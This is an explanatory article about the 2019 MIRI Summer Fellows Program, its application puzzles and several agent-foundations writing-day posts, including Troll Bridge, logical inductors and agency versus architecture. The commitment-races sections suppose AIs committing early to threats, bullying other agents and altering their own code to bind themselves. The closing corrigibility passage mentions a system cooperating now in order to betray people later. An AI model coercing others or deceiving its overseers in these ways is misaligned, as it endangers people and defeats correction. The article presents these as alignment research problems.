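# The 2019 MIRI Summer Fellows Program and its agent foundations projects

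## What was the 2019 program, and who taught there?

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a residential program for people who wanted to do technical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their users want even when the systems are much more capable than the users. The fifth program took place from 9 to 24 August 2019 in Bodega Bay, California, north of San Francisco. Two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran it together. Attendees spent 22 August writing posts for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two connected discussion sites. Those posts are the program's main public output.

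MIRI is a mathematics and computer science research group in Berkeley, California. In a fundraising post that December, MIRI (2019) gave its goal as understanding how to reliably "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals. It was hiring at the time, and it called its workshops the best way it knew to set talented people on a path into AI research. CFAR teaches techniques for reasoning and for catching one's own errors. In a year-end progress report, CFAR (2019) estimated that about half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019 went into recruiting and training people for technical safety research, through MSFP and a second series of workshops also run with MIRI. For both organizations, then, MSFP was partly a way to find future researchers.

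### Agent foundations and embedded agency

The program leaned toward agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what an agent is and how it should reason and choose. An agent here is anything that selects actions to achieve a goal, such as a person or a chess program. The chess program is an easy case because it is outside the game. No piece represents it, and its calculations don't change the board until it moves.

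Most agents are not separate from their surroundings in this way. Embedded agency is the name for the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. Ben Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2* (2019) quotes a writing-day post in which John Wentworth described the central idea as breaking open the black boxes that people call agents and seeing what goes on inside.

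A robot that works in a warehouse cannot plan its routes with a complete model of the warehouse, because the robot's computer is in there too. The model would have to include the memory that holds it, the contents of that memory, and so on without end. The robot therefore needs a coarser model, and somebody has to work out what that model can leave out and how far the robot should trust conclusions drawn from it. Wentworth (2019) similarly notes in *Cartographic Processes* that the territory a map describes may include the map itself. The robot also cannot first predict the state of the warehouse and then choose its plan, because where the boxes will be at noon depends on what it decides now.

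The MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote an introduction to these problems, also titled *Embedded Agency*. MIRI's list of topics for a revised version includes logical uncertainty (uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the reasoner has not yet worked out), Newcomblike problems (choices that someone has predicted before the agent makes them) and Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize it).

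### What the program offered

In its call for applications, MIRI described MSFP as an extended retreat for mathematicians and programmers. Food and lodging were free, but participants had to stay on site and largely undistracted, with no appointments in other cities and no large deadlines just afterwards. The MIRI event page lists arrival at 2 p.m. on 9 August and departure at 11 a.m. on 24 August. The fourteen full days in between match the "14-day program" that CFAR (2019) described in a newsletter at the end of the month. CFAR counted 31 participants. The 2018 program, called the AI Summer Fellows Program, was longer and probably smaller, as MIRI (2018) had planned for 18 days and 20 to 24 people.

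The organizers hoped to improve participants in four areas, which CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* page calls skills:

- "Doing rationality inside a human brain", meaning an accurate understanding of what drives one's own thinking, so that one can allow for biases and blind spots.
- Epistemic rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs. The organizers stressed "deconfusion", which here means noticing where the steps of an argument fail to connect, especially in predictions about future AI.
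- Grounding in the research landscape: knowing where the leading researchers disagree and why a question looks urgent under one set of assumptions and pointless under another.
- Generative research skill, which covers finding a good question, making progress on it and passing the results on through talks, papers and models.

The 2018 description was more specific about content, listing crash courses in reflection (roughly, reasoning about one's own reasoning), logical uncertainty and decision theory, along with technical forecasting. The 2019 description lists no such courses and focuses much more on research habits. Both descriptions are advertisements rather than timetables, so what was actually taught may have differed.

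### Selection

Applications closed on 31 March. MIRI interviewed finalists by video call in the first half of April and sent out decisions the same month. MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* asked for a short account of the applicant's technical background, but gave more space to how the applicant thought. It asked about a time the applicant had been wrong and for an explanation of embedded agency that a bright middle schooler could understand. It also asked for a technical claim the applicant disagreed with, and suggested choosing one from people such as Garrabrant and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

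One of the two puzzles on the form concerns an infinite universe in which infinitely many beings each flip a coin. Infinitely many see heads, infinitely many see tails, and infinitely many see the coin land on its side. The puzzle is to say what, if anything, is wrong with concluding from this that you have a 1/3 chance of seeing your own coin land on its side.

The form has no answer key, but the error is in going from "infinitely many in each group" to "an equal share for each group". The premises are fine, because if each independent flip has some chance, however small, of ending on its side, infinitely many flips will almost certainly include infinitely many such landings. But infinite groups can have unequal shares. There are infinitely many multiples of 1,000 and infinitely many whole numbers that are not, yet only one in a thousand of the first million numbers is a multiple. The method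 also contradicts itself. If we divide the heads into those where the face on the coin points roughly north and those where it points roughly south, there are now four infinite groups, and the same reasoning gives a chance of 1/4 for the side landing, although nothing about the coin has changed.

The right answer is *p*, which depends on the physics of the coin. One can recover it by finding the fraction of flips that ended on their side in a region of space, then letting the region grow. By the law of large numbers, the fraction approaches *p*. A strong applicant might add that this depends on the order of counting. Because there are infinitely many of each outcome, someone could list one side landing, one heads and one tails in turn forever, and would get 1/3. Counting by growing regions of space is the natural choice, but cosmologists who study infinite universes still have to defend the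 order they choose.

The other puzzle is ordinary probability. One bag holds two red marbles and another holds three blue marbles and one red. You pick a bag at random, draw a red marble, and then draw again from the same bag without putting the first marble back. The chance of a second red is 4/5, not the 1/2 you might guess because there are two bags. The first draw is always red from the all-red bag but red only a quarter of the time from the mixed bag, so drawing red makes the all-red bag four times as likely as the mixed one. The mixed bag would then have no red marbles left, so the second marble is red only if you picked the all-red bag.

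Both puzzles test whether an applicant can question a plausible step and see that it fails, which is close to what the organizers meant by deconfusion. They require no knowledge of machine learning.

### The shorter workshops for computer scientists

MIRI and CFAR also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops that began in February 2018. AIRCS workshops lasted five days and took place about every two months, whereas MSFP lasted two weeks and ran once a year. In a comment on the event page, the organizers said that AIRCS focused more on computer science and MSFP more on mathematics, and that MSFP was aimed more at people interested in the sub-problems of embedded agency.

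The purpose of AIRCS is also better documented. According to CFAR, the workshops were meant to recruit and train programmers for technical alignment work, mainly to benefit MIRI's research, and the curriculum was roughly half rationality and half alignment. By December 2019 MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. CFAR counted twelve graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and judged that the workshops had played a real part in nine of those cases. CFAR was estimating its own influence in a text that also asked for donations, and it admitted that such effects were hard to measure. It gave no comparable breakdown for MSFP.

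### Who taught

CFAR's one-paragraph August newsletter is the best evidence on teaching. Staff from CFAR and MIRI worked with the 31 participants. According to CFAR, participants attempted research directly, practiced conversational and thinking techniques, and practiced letting their own tastes, interests and confusions direct the work "(some of the time)". Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch visited and spoke about their research agendas, but the newsletter does not describe what they presented. Its account largely matches the plan in the call for applications, which included an overview of CFAR's rationality material, a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research on open questions alongside MIRI staff.

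The only conversational technique that CFAR names is double crux, a way of handling disagreement. A crux is a claim that would change a person's opinion if they changed their mind about it. In a double crux, two people look for a claim that is a crux for both. Suppose one fellow thinks a mathematical theory of agency will help make AI safe and another thinks it will not. After some discussion, they find that both opinions depend on whether engineers could apply such a theory to neural networks. The first would change their mind if engineers could not, and the second would if engineers could. The two fellows can then set aside the original dispute and look for evidence on the narrower question.

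CFAR and MIRI do not name the teaching staff in any of these announcements and newsletters, and searches found no staff list or full account by a participant. Shlegeris wrote in November 2019, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, that he taught classes and led discussions at AIRCS workshops, but he did not mention teaching at MSFP. Several MIRI researchers published posts on the writing day, which shows that they took part in the writing but not that they taught classes.

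A few records of the working conversations survive. In *Cartographic Processes*, which appeared three days after the program ended, Wentworth thanks a LessWrong user called romeostevensit for working through an idea with him "at MSFP 2019". The idea is that a thermostat is a thermometer in reverse, because it makes the room match its display. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Demski recalled explaining a change in his views to Daniel Kokotajlo, who then wrote one of the best-known posts of the writing day. Demski does not say where they talked.

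### The writing day

Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, announced the writing day on the site that Thursday and looked after the resulting posts. In the *Announcement* (2019), Pace wrote that participants had a whole day to write whatever posts they liked, as practice in using a forum for research. According to a reply beneath it, apparently also by Pace, most of them were not used to publishing online. The point was for them to experience the whole process of writing, publishing and getting feedback, some of it in person. Holding the posts back for a gentler schedule would have weakened the exercise, just as it does not help to wait a week before sending an email one is nervous about.

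Some forum regulars saw a drawback to this. LessWrong received five or six posts on an average day, and the 2018 writing day had produced 28. One commenter thought that so many posts at once would greatly reduce the attention each received, and that first-time authors might take the silence personally. The commenter also worried about the quality of replies, because they had found it hard to focus on one post with so many others to read. Another suggested that each author flip a coin to decide whether to publish that day or the next. To draw attention back to the posts, Pace published roundups of a few at a time over the following weeks. The first two covered nine posts.

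The exact number of posts is slightly uncertain. Pace counted 34 in the second roundup, written in less than 24 hours. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, the collection Pace (2019) put together that October, has 33 entries, or 32 without the announcement. Ruby (2019), in *LW Team Updates*, says only "several dozen". One of the missing posts may be Wentworth's "Embedded Agency via Abstraction", which isn't in the collection, though MIRI named it as a highlight of the day in its next newsletter.

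*AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists 28 posts from 10 July 2018, an event that MIRI's *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) called a "one-day blogathon". The 2019 collection has 32 posts, a modest increase given that the program had also grown. These posts come from 24 lead authors, including Wentworth, who wrote four. Excluding Pace and the three authors whom MIRI claimed as its own leaves 20, so even if all 20 were fellows, around ten of the 31 participants have no post in the collection.

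The table groups the posts by subject, based on their titles and, where Pace described them, his descriptions. Several would fit in more than one row. The last column marks authors whose writing-day posts MIRI listed under "MIRI staff and interns". That heading does not separate staff from interns, but MIRI's *October 2019 Newsletter* (2019) calls Demski a MIRI researcher, and MIRI elsewhere calls Garrabrant one too. Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, could have been either. Evan Hubinger has no mark because MIRI did not introduce him as its newest addition until December.

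| Subject | Posts | Example | Posts by MIRI authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory, games and utility functions | 8 | "The Commitment Races problem" (Kokotajlo) | "Troll Bridge" (Demski, staff) |
| What agents are and how to study them | 6 | "Deconfuse Yourself about Agency" (Kovarik) | "Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?" (Garrabrant, staff) |
| Designing and overseeing safe systems | 6 | "Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility" (Hubinger) | "Vaniver's View on Factored Cognition" (Graves, staff or intern) |
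| Logic, probability and computation | 5 | "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction" (Wentworth) | None confirmed |
| Human thinking and learning | 4 | "Actually updating" (SaraHax) | "Intentional Bucket Errors" (Garrabrant, staff) |
| Intelligence and the speed of AI progress | 3 | "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" (Kokotajlo) | None confirmed |

Nineteen of the 32 posts fall in the rows on decision theory, agents, and logic and probability, which together roughly cover agent foundations. This is to be expected, since the program recruited people interested in embedded agency. The other 13 range from corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) to whether one project could still become dominant if AI develops gradually.

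The posts received uneven attention, as the commenters had feared, though crowding may not have been the cause. About six years later, the 32 posts in the collection had 426 comments. "Troll Bridge" and the two posts by Kokotajlo had 162 of them, while half of the posts had seven or fewer.

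## What did the posts say about uncertainty, choice and commitment?

The first post on the writing day, after the announcement, was John Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, which is about logical uncertainty. For example, a reasoner betting on whether a particular digit of pi is 3 needs a probability before anyone has computed the digit, and 1/10 is a sensible start.

### Logical inductors as markets

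A logical inductor produces such numbers and revises them as it computes. Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers defined it in terms of trading. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if someone proves the statement and $0 if someone disproves it, and the price of the share serves as the statement's probability. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit them. (Polynomial time means that the trader's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

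The MIRI researchers showed that many useful, probability-like properties follow from this one condition. They also built an extremely slow algorithm that meets it by simulating a market of all the polynomial-time traders. Wentworth, whom MIRI did not list among its staff and interns, wanted to prove the converse. His theorem is that every logical inductor has exactly the same prices as some market containing every polynomial-time trader.

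The proof starts with a single trader, T. Let P be the prices, and let T(P) be the portfolio T wants at those prices, counting shares it has sold as negative. Let M(P) be the portfolio that everyone else in the market wants, taken together. The market clears when each purchase has a matching sale:

T(P) + M(P) = 0

We know P and T, so we can solve for the rest of the market:

M(P) = −T(P)

M has to take the other side of every trade T makes at the prices we want to reproduce, and only at those prices. If M did this at all possible prices, any prices would clear the market.

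The argument so far ignores what M can afford, so it would work even for foolish prices. Suppose T buys a share in the claim about pi from M for $0.40. T gains $0.60 from M if the claim is true and loses $0.40 to M if it is false, so M can lose at most $0.60.

Now suppose T can quickly recognize true claims of this kind, and the price stays at $0.40. T gains $0.60 on every trade, so M has lost $60 after 100 trades and will eventually go broke however much money it starts with. But if the price rises to $1 after five trades, T has nothing more to gain. M loses $3, and any budget above that is enough.

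The same holds in general, because M's losses are T's gains. If T exploits the prices, no finite budget will keep M in the market. If it cannot, T's gains have a limit, and M needs only a budget above that limit. This requires T to have a budget too. Otherwise, T could have unlimited possible gains and still not count as exploiting the prices, because it also risked unlimited losses.

When there are many traders, M takes the opposite of their combined portfolio. Wentworth writes that this works even for infinitely many traders, as long as their budgets add up to a finite amount. This condition is too weak, since a trader with a tiny budget can still make a large profit, and infinitely many finite profits can have an infinite total. But we can scale down the traders' stakes until their largest possible profits are below $0.50, $0.25, $0.125 and so on. M then never loses more than $1, and the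 theorem holds.

A commenter pointed out that the original construction was not a market in this sense. It has one combined "supertrader" and a mechanism that sets prices the supertrader cannot exploit, but nobody on the other side of the trades. The commenter also offered a shorter argument. A trader that always does the opposite of T runs in polynomial time if T does, so a market of all polynomial-time traders already contains it, making a separate M unnecessary. However, traders who cancel out at every price leave the price undetermined, so this market could sustain the inductor's prices, but nothing in the trading would lead to them.

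The theorem shows only that some market would have the same prices as a logical inductor, so building one doesn't require simulating a market. Wentworth saw the theorem as one case of a pattern. A standard argument holds that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximizing a single utility function, meaning a numerical score for outcomes. He argued that under weaker assumptions, the same kind of condition gives a market of subagents instead. For example, a couple might have to agree on any change, with one wanting money and the other free time. They may turn down a job with better pay and longer hours, but might also refuse to give up that job if they already had it. A single score for the two jobs would normally favor either taking the job or giving it up.

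### Troll Bridge

An agent needs more than good probabilities to choose an action. It also has to compare what would happen under each available action, including those it will reject. *Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, is a counterexample to several ways of making that comparison. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent can reach its destination by a bridge or by wading through a stream, which is safe but worse. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the formal version, the payoffs are:

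| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses, and its logic is consistent | +10 |
| The agent takes the stream | 0 |
| The agent crosses, and its logic is inconsistent | −10 |

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I do this, my payoff will be that", and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. A logic is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction, and from a contradiction it can prove anything. Mathematicians generally believe PA is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

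The argument applies Löb's theorem to the statement S, "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". By the theorem, if PA can prove that S follows from the existence of a proof of S, then PA can prove S.

1. Suppose that PA proves S, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays +10 or 0. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent really does, so PA is inconsistent.
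3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can carry out all of this reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds this proof, along with a proof that the stream pays 0, and stays off the bridge.

Demski thinks it makes sense for the agent not to cross the bridge, since it acts only on proof and cannot prove that the bridge is safe. His objection is that the agent is certain the bridge would have blown up, when it should be unsure, and reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

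Demski later added a version for an agent that weighs probabilities, in which the decision itself is wrong. This agent follows a "chicken rule" of crossing if it ever becomes certain that it will not cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar proof then makes the agent certain that crossing would end in an explosion, and Demski notes that it would refuse to cross even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001. With that penalty, an agent that gave the bridge just a 1 percent chance of holding would expect to gain about 0.1 from crossing.

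Experience may not help, because according to Demski, an agent that uses logical induction and occasionally explores at random could cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then start refusing once it found the proof. He leaves out the derivation for this case.

Dropping the chicken rule is not a solution either, because the rule blocks a more common error. Without it, an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill might prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and therefore take the $5. The statement is then true only because the agent never took the $10.

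The main reply to the post was that the agent's reasoning is sane. One commenter argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves, but rejects this winning move, believing that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would botch the checkmate. The commenter replied that skill can vary from day to day, so a move that looks foolish may be evidence about how well the player will play the next few. Demski conceded this and allowed that the agent that needs proofs might be reasonable after all, but maintained that the probabilistic agent's reasoning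 is circular, because it has no prior reason to think that crossing is foolish.

Demski's position is stronger here, because the commenter's argument works only for an agent that must have a proof before it crosses, and the probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk. Another commenter attributed the mistake to confusing an observer's point of view with the agent's. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent, while it is still deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause.

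Demski thought the remedy might be a full account of logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Pace's collection includes another post on that problem, Donald Hobson's "Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs, Part 1", which uses graphs of propositions and has no comments. Lukas Finnveden's "Formalising decision theory is hard" covers the wider difficulty of turning a theory of choice into exact rules and has 19 comments.

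Löb's theorem is also a problem for agents that want to remain the same over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes it as a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. Reasoning with probabilities avoids the obstacle in that setting, but it does not lead the agent to cross the bridge.

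### Commitment races

The troll follows a fixed rule, but other agents can adjust their behavior to what they expect, and this was part of what changed Demski's mind about his own research. In *November 2019 Research Thoughts*, Demski (2019) recalls a long effort to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned the facts of its situation. Around December 2018 he gave up that goal and turned toward learning theory, which does not treat learning and choosing as separate problems. He explained this change of view to Kokotajlo, who then wrote *The Commitment Races problem*, which Demski thought captured "a good chunk of it". Kokotajlo, who was not on MIRI's list of staff and interns either, argues that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and that agents may have reason to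 make them too early.

The game of Chicken is the simplest case. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The numbers here are illustrative, with A's payoff first:

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B can only choose between −1 and −10, so B swerves and A gets +1. B could have done the same to A, so each driver wants to be first. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they both get −10.

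Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean an agent that cares only about the expected consequences of its options and not about how those options came about. He argues that such an agent is a bully, because it makes threats whenever it expects to gain from them, and a coward, because it gives in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect.

An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in clock time. A capable AI might discover another agent's commitment just by thinking about it, and then find that giving in is its best option. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

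Agents that want only to defend themselves can face the same problem. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit early to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

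He gives no figures, but a small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose A and B have 100 units of energy to divide, and get nothing if they fail to agree. A gains one point per unit. B gains two points per unit but can't use more than 50 units, so each could gain at most 100 points. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 units, which maximizes the product of their gains (50 × 100 = 5,000). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 units and B about 33, so each gains about 67 of its possible 100 points.

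If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 67 units and B demands 50, for a total of 117. Each regards the other as a bully, though neither is trying to cheat, and both must now fight. If they had swapped rules, they would have demanded only 83 units in total, leaving some unclaimed.

Kokotajlo answered several objections in advance. One is that a clever AI would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. He replied that the race pushes AIs to commit before they are that clever. Another is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI could alter its own code and might also be harder to retaliate against. He also argued that such fights do happen among people, especially where there is no government, and that we should want AIs to do better.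 A third objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments might be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hoped so but would not count on it. He initially described his claims as "weakly held", and in September 2020 added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

### Yudkowsky's disagreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a comment that only agents that behave like idiots when they meet a committed opponent get into commitment races. His example was the ultimatum game, in which two players share $10 only if they agree on the split. Suppose he considers $5 each fair, and the other player has committed to accept no less than $6. Yudkowsky would accept this split with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player's expected payoff is then slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6), so they would have done better to ask for $5, however early they committed.

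Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well. He was less sure about the AIs people will actually build, since the standard theories of rational choice are consequentialist in his narrow sense. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem since 2009, did not know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning from one game to a general theory. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

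His rule also depends on what each player considers fair. In the energy example, B thinks A's fair share is 50 units, so B would agree to A's demand for 67 with a probability just under 3/4. About a quarter of the time, both would get nothing, even though neither was trying to exploit the other. This is much better than certain war, but the rule only reduces the damage from their disagreement about fairness and doesn't eliminate it.

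### Proposals since

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in Chicken could resist the other driver's commitment by wearing a blindfold, because the other driver would then have no reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is itself much like a commitment.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) builds on a similar idea. Two AIs want to divide a pie, and each commits to a share before simulating the other, so both can think for as long as they like. If their commitments overlap, each destroys part of the other's share in proportion to the overlap. Suppose both commit to 51 percent. They take 50 percent each, and each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent. Each also destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short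 of 51. Each cut increases the shortfall and leads to a smaller cut, until both AIs have 47 percent, so an overlap of two points destroys six percent of the pie.

Within four days, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An AI could gain by making an exception for any opponent that had irrevocably committed itself without knowing about the exception. Giving in to such an opponent avoids a damaging fight and does not encourage others to commit themselves, because an opponent who knew of the exception would not qualify. But if AIs reason this way, committing early and in ignorance becomes a winning move again. The author still thought proportional punishment might keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

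The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, has tried to make the fights less damaging instead of preventing the disagreement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) dates the agenda to April 2026, after a February workshop on what AI companies could do to make such changes more likely.

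In one version, the agents make the same demands as before, but if they cannot agree, they simulate a war and honor its result. A and B would still deadlock over 67 and 50 units, but they would then divide the energy according to the simulation and destroy none of it. In another, an agent gives its successor a "surrogate goal", a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. This is meant to make opponents threaten the new goal instead. If the new goal is the survival of a worthless pile of stones, carrying out the threat destroys only the stones. Neither version requires the agents to agree on what is fair.

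It is unclear whether each agent would choose to take part. If conflict is less harmful, the other side may be tempted to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a follow-up post on this obstacle and two others: an agent may want to signal aggressiveness by opting out, and the agents may insist on different improvements.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that an early mistake could rule them out. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval and a war then kills the humans, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment.

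## Can agency be recognized from behavior?

In his writing-day post, Scott Garrabrant asks whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. Behavior is what a system does in response to each input, and architecture is how it works inside. The research group Dovetail later took up the question, and its *Behavior versus structure* illustrates the difference with sorting programs. Given the same input, quicksort and bubble sort return the same list, but they use different steps to produce it.

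The distinction matters for safety because nobody can test a system on every input. A system's behavior in untested situations depends on its architecture, so it would help to know what good test results imply about the architecture.

Garrabrant suggested that an agent-like architecture could be defined as one that has a world model and a goal, and searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. A typical chess program fits this definition, since it represents the board, aims for checkmate and tries out moves in its representation before playing one. Garrabrant invited readers to use whatever definition would make the theorem true.

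### Lookup tables and causal history

A giant lookup table that lists a good action for every possible sequence of observations could play chess as well as the chess program does, without a model, a goal or a search. Garrabrant did not count it as a direct counterexample, because something has to fill in the table, and perhaps only an agent-like process could do that. A program could print every possible table, but something would still have to find the good one, and that might take an agent too.

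Garrabrant therefore proposed a longer conjecture, that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to your attention. He compared this to the claim that correlation does imply causation. Ice cream sales don't cause drownings, but hot weather increases both. Similarly, a lookup table that plays good chess may not be an agent, but an agent would have played some part in producing or finding it.

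The conjecture appears to conflict with Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if some programs have a certain behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can always tell from a program's code whether the program has that behavior. For example, suppose a chess program must complete a long calculation before its first move. It will play chess only if the calculation ends, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary calculation ends. Garrabrant wanted a class of agent-like programs that one could specify equally well by code or by behavior, which the theorem seems to rule out. He thought a probabilistic claim covering the program's whole causal history might still hold.

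The conflict is also avoided if agent-like behavior requires a certain architecture but the architecture doesn't guarantee the behavior. Similarly, every program that prints something contains a print instruction. Checking whether a program contains one is easy, even though there is no general way to tell whether the program will ever reach it. If agency worked the same way, showing that a system lacks the architecture would be enough to certify that it will never act like an agent.

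Garrabrant mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was true, useful and faithful to the original question. Defining agent-like behavior as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce makes the claim true but empty. A commenter used the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, to show that loose definitions of architecture have a similar effect. If any information about the world counts as a world model, and any process that yields information about outcomes counts as search, then the wasp's evolutionary history supplies both. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution, though he suspected that evolution alone could not produce behavior much more agent-like than the wasp's. He still thought that trying to prove the claim would help people work out what the terms should mean.

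### Agency as a way of predicting

Vojta Kovarik's "Deconfuse Yourself about Agency", which grew out of discussions with other participants and the organizers, replaces the question of whether something is an agent with the question of how well different models predict it. People often predict animals and other people by imagining them as versions of themselves with unusual goals or abilities. Kovarik extended this to other architectures, such as a tree-search program, a lookup table or a random generator. One chooses an architecture and its settings, then checks how well the resulting model predicts the system. On this view, calling a system agent-like means that it can be predicted accurately by a model whose architecture the speaker considers agent-like.

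Kovarik defined a model's prediction error as its expected Brier score. For a binary event, this score is (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C. It should turn the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer, but a loose wire makes it do the opposite 10 percent of the time. Here are two models of it:

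- **An agent with a goal.** This model assumes that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20°C and fails 10 percent of the time. In a cold room it gives the heater a 0.9 chance of being on. Its expected error is 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09, and the error in a warm room is the same.
- **A random generator.** This model always gives the heater a 0.5 chance of being on, so its error is (0.5)² = 0.25 whatever happens.

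The agent model is clearly better. But a two-row lookup table that gives a 0.9 chance of "on" in a cold room and 0.1 in a warm one makes the same predictions, so it also scores 0.09. Kovarik did not see such ties as a defect. A system can look agent-like and non-agent-like at once, and he thought overlooking this caused most of the confusion about agency. For example, humans seem to be agents, but if determinism is true, some fixed list of actions also describes everything a person will do.

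The tie means that prediction error cannot be used to answer Garrabrant's question. Kovarik told a commenter that architecture is an objective feature of a system, while agent-like behavior is in the mind of an observer.

### The ant colony

Kovarik considered the simple form of Garrabrant's claim false. Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation, can produce intelligent behavior. After training, however, the policy is fixed and works like a large lookup table.

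Kovarik also rejected the version that includes causal history, using an ant colony as a counterexample. A colony behaves like an agent, but he thought that neither the colony nor evolution, the process that produced it, had an agent-like architecture. He left open the weaker claim that agent-like behavior always has some "interesting physical structure" in its history. When a commenter asked what this meant, he said that the term might be misleading and that he did not really know what an architecture was at the level of physics.

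The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that agency implies the ability to learn about an environment and use that knowledge to pursue a goal. A system that cannot learn needs built-in knowledge, and in a complex environment that knowledge probably came from an earlier learning process. By this standard, Q-learning is an agent but the policy it produces is not. Evolution is a weak agent, and an ant colony is perhaps slightly agentic because it can learn a little.

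Kovarik agreed that this ability was especially important for alignment, but he thought "agency" had too many other connotations and that "intelligence", which Kosoy had suggested in passing, was a better name for it.

Whether the ant colony is a counterexample therefore depends on whether evolution counts as agent-like. If it does, as Garrabrant and Kosoy preferred, the colony has something agent-like in its history and is consistent with the longer conjecture. But evolution is also in the history of every program people have written, including those that do nothing agent-like. Counting evolution therefore preserves the conjecture by making it very uninformative about any particular program.

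### Three posts about looking inside

To confirm that a system will always behave in a certain way, one would have to test every input, but one can check a property of its mechanism by inspecting it. Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) therefore tried to describe corrigibility in terms of a system's parts. One idea was a system that changes its world model to match the world but never changes the world to match the model. Similar restrictions might make a system indifferent to being shut off, or make it myopic, so that it considers only the question in front of it. A myopic system would have nothing to gain from cooperating now in order to betray people later. Demski was skeptical because a system that looked only one second ahead would still consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half. Hubinger also considered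 a system that respects people's short-term preferences, but the commenter Wei Dai asked how it would distinguish those from long-term ones.

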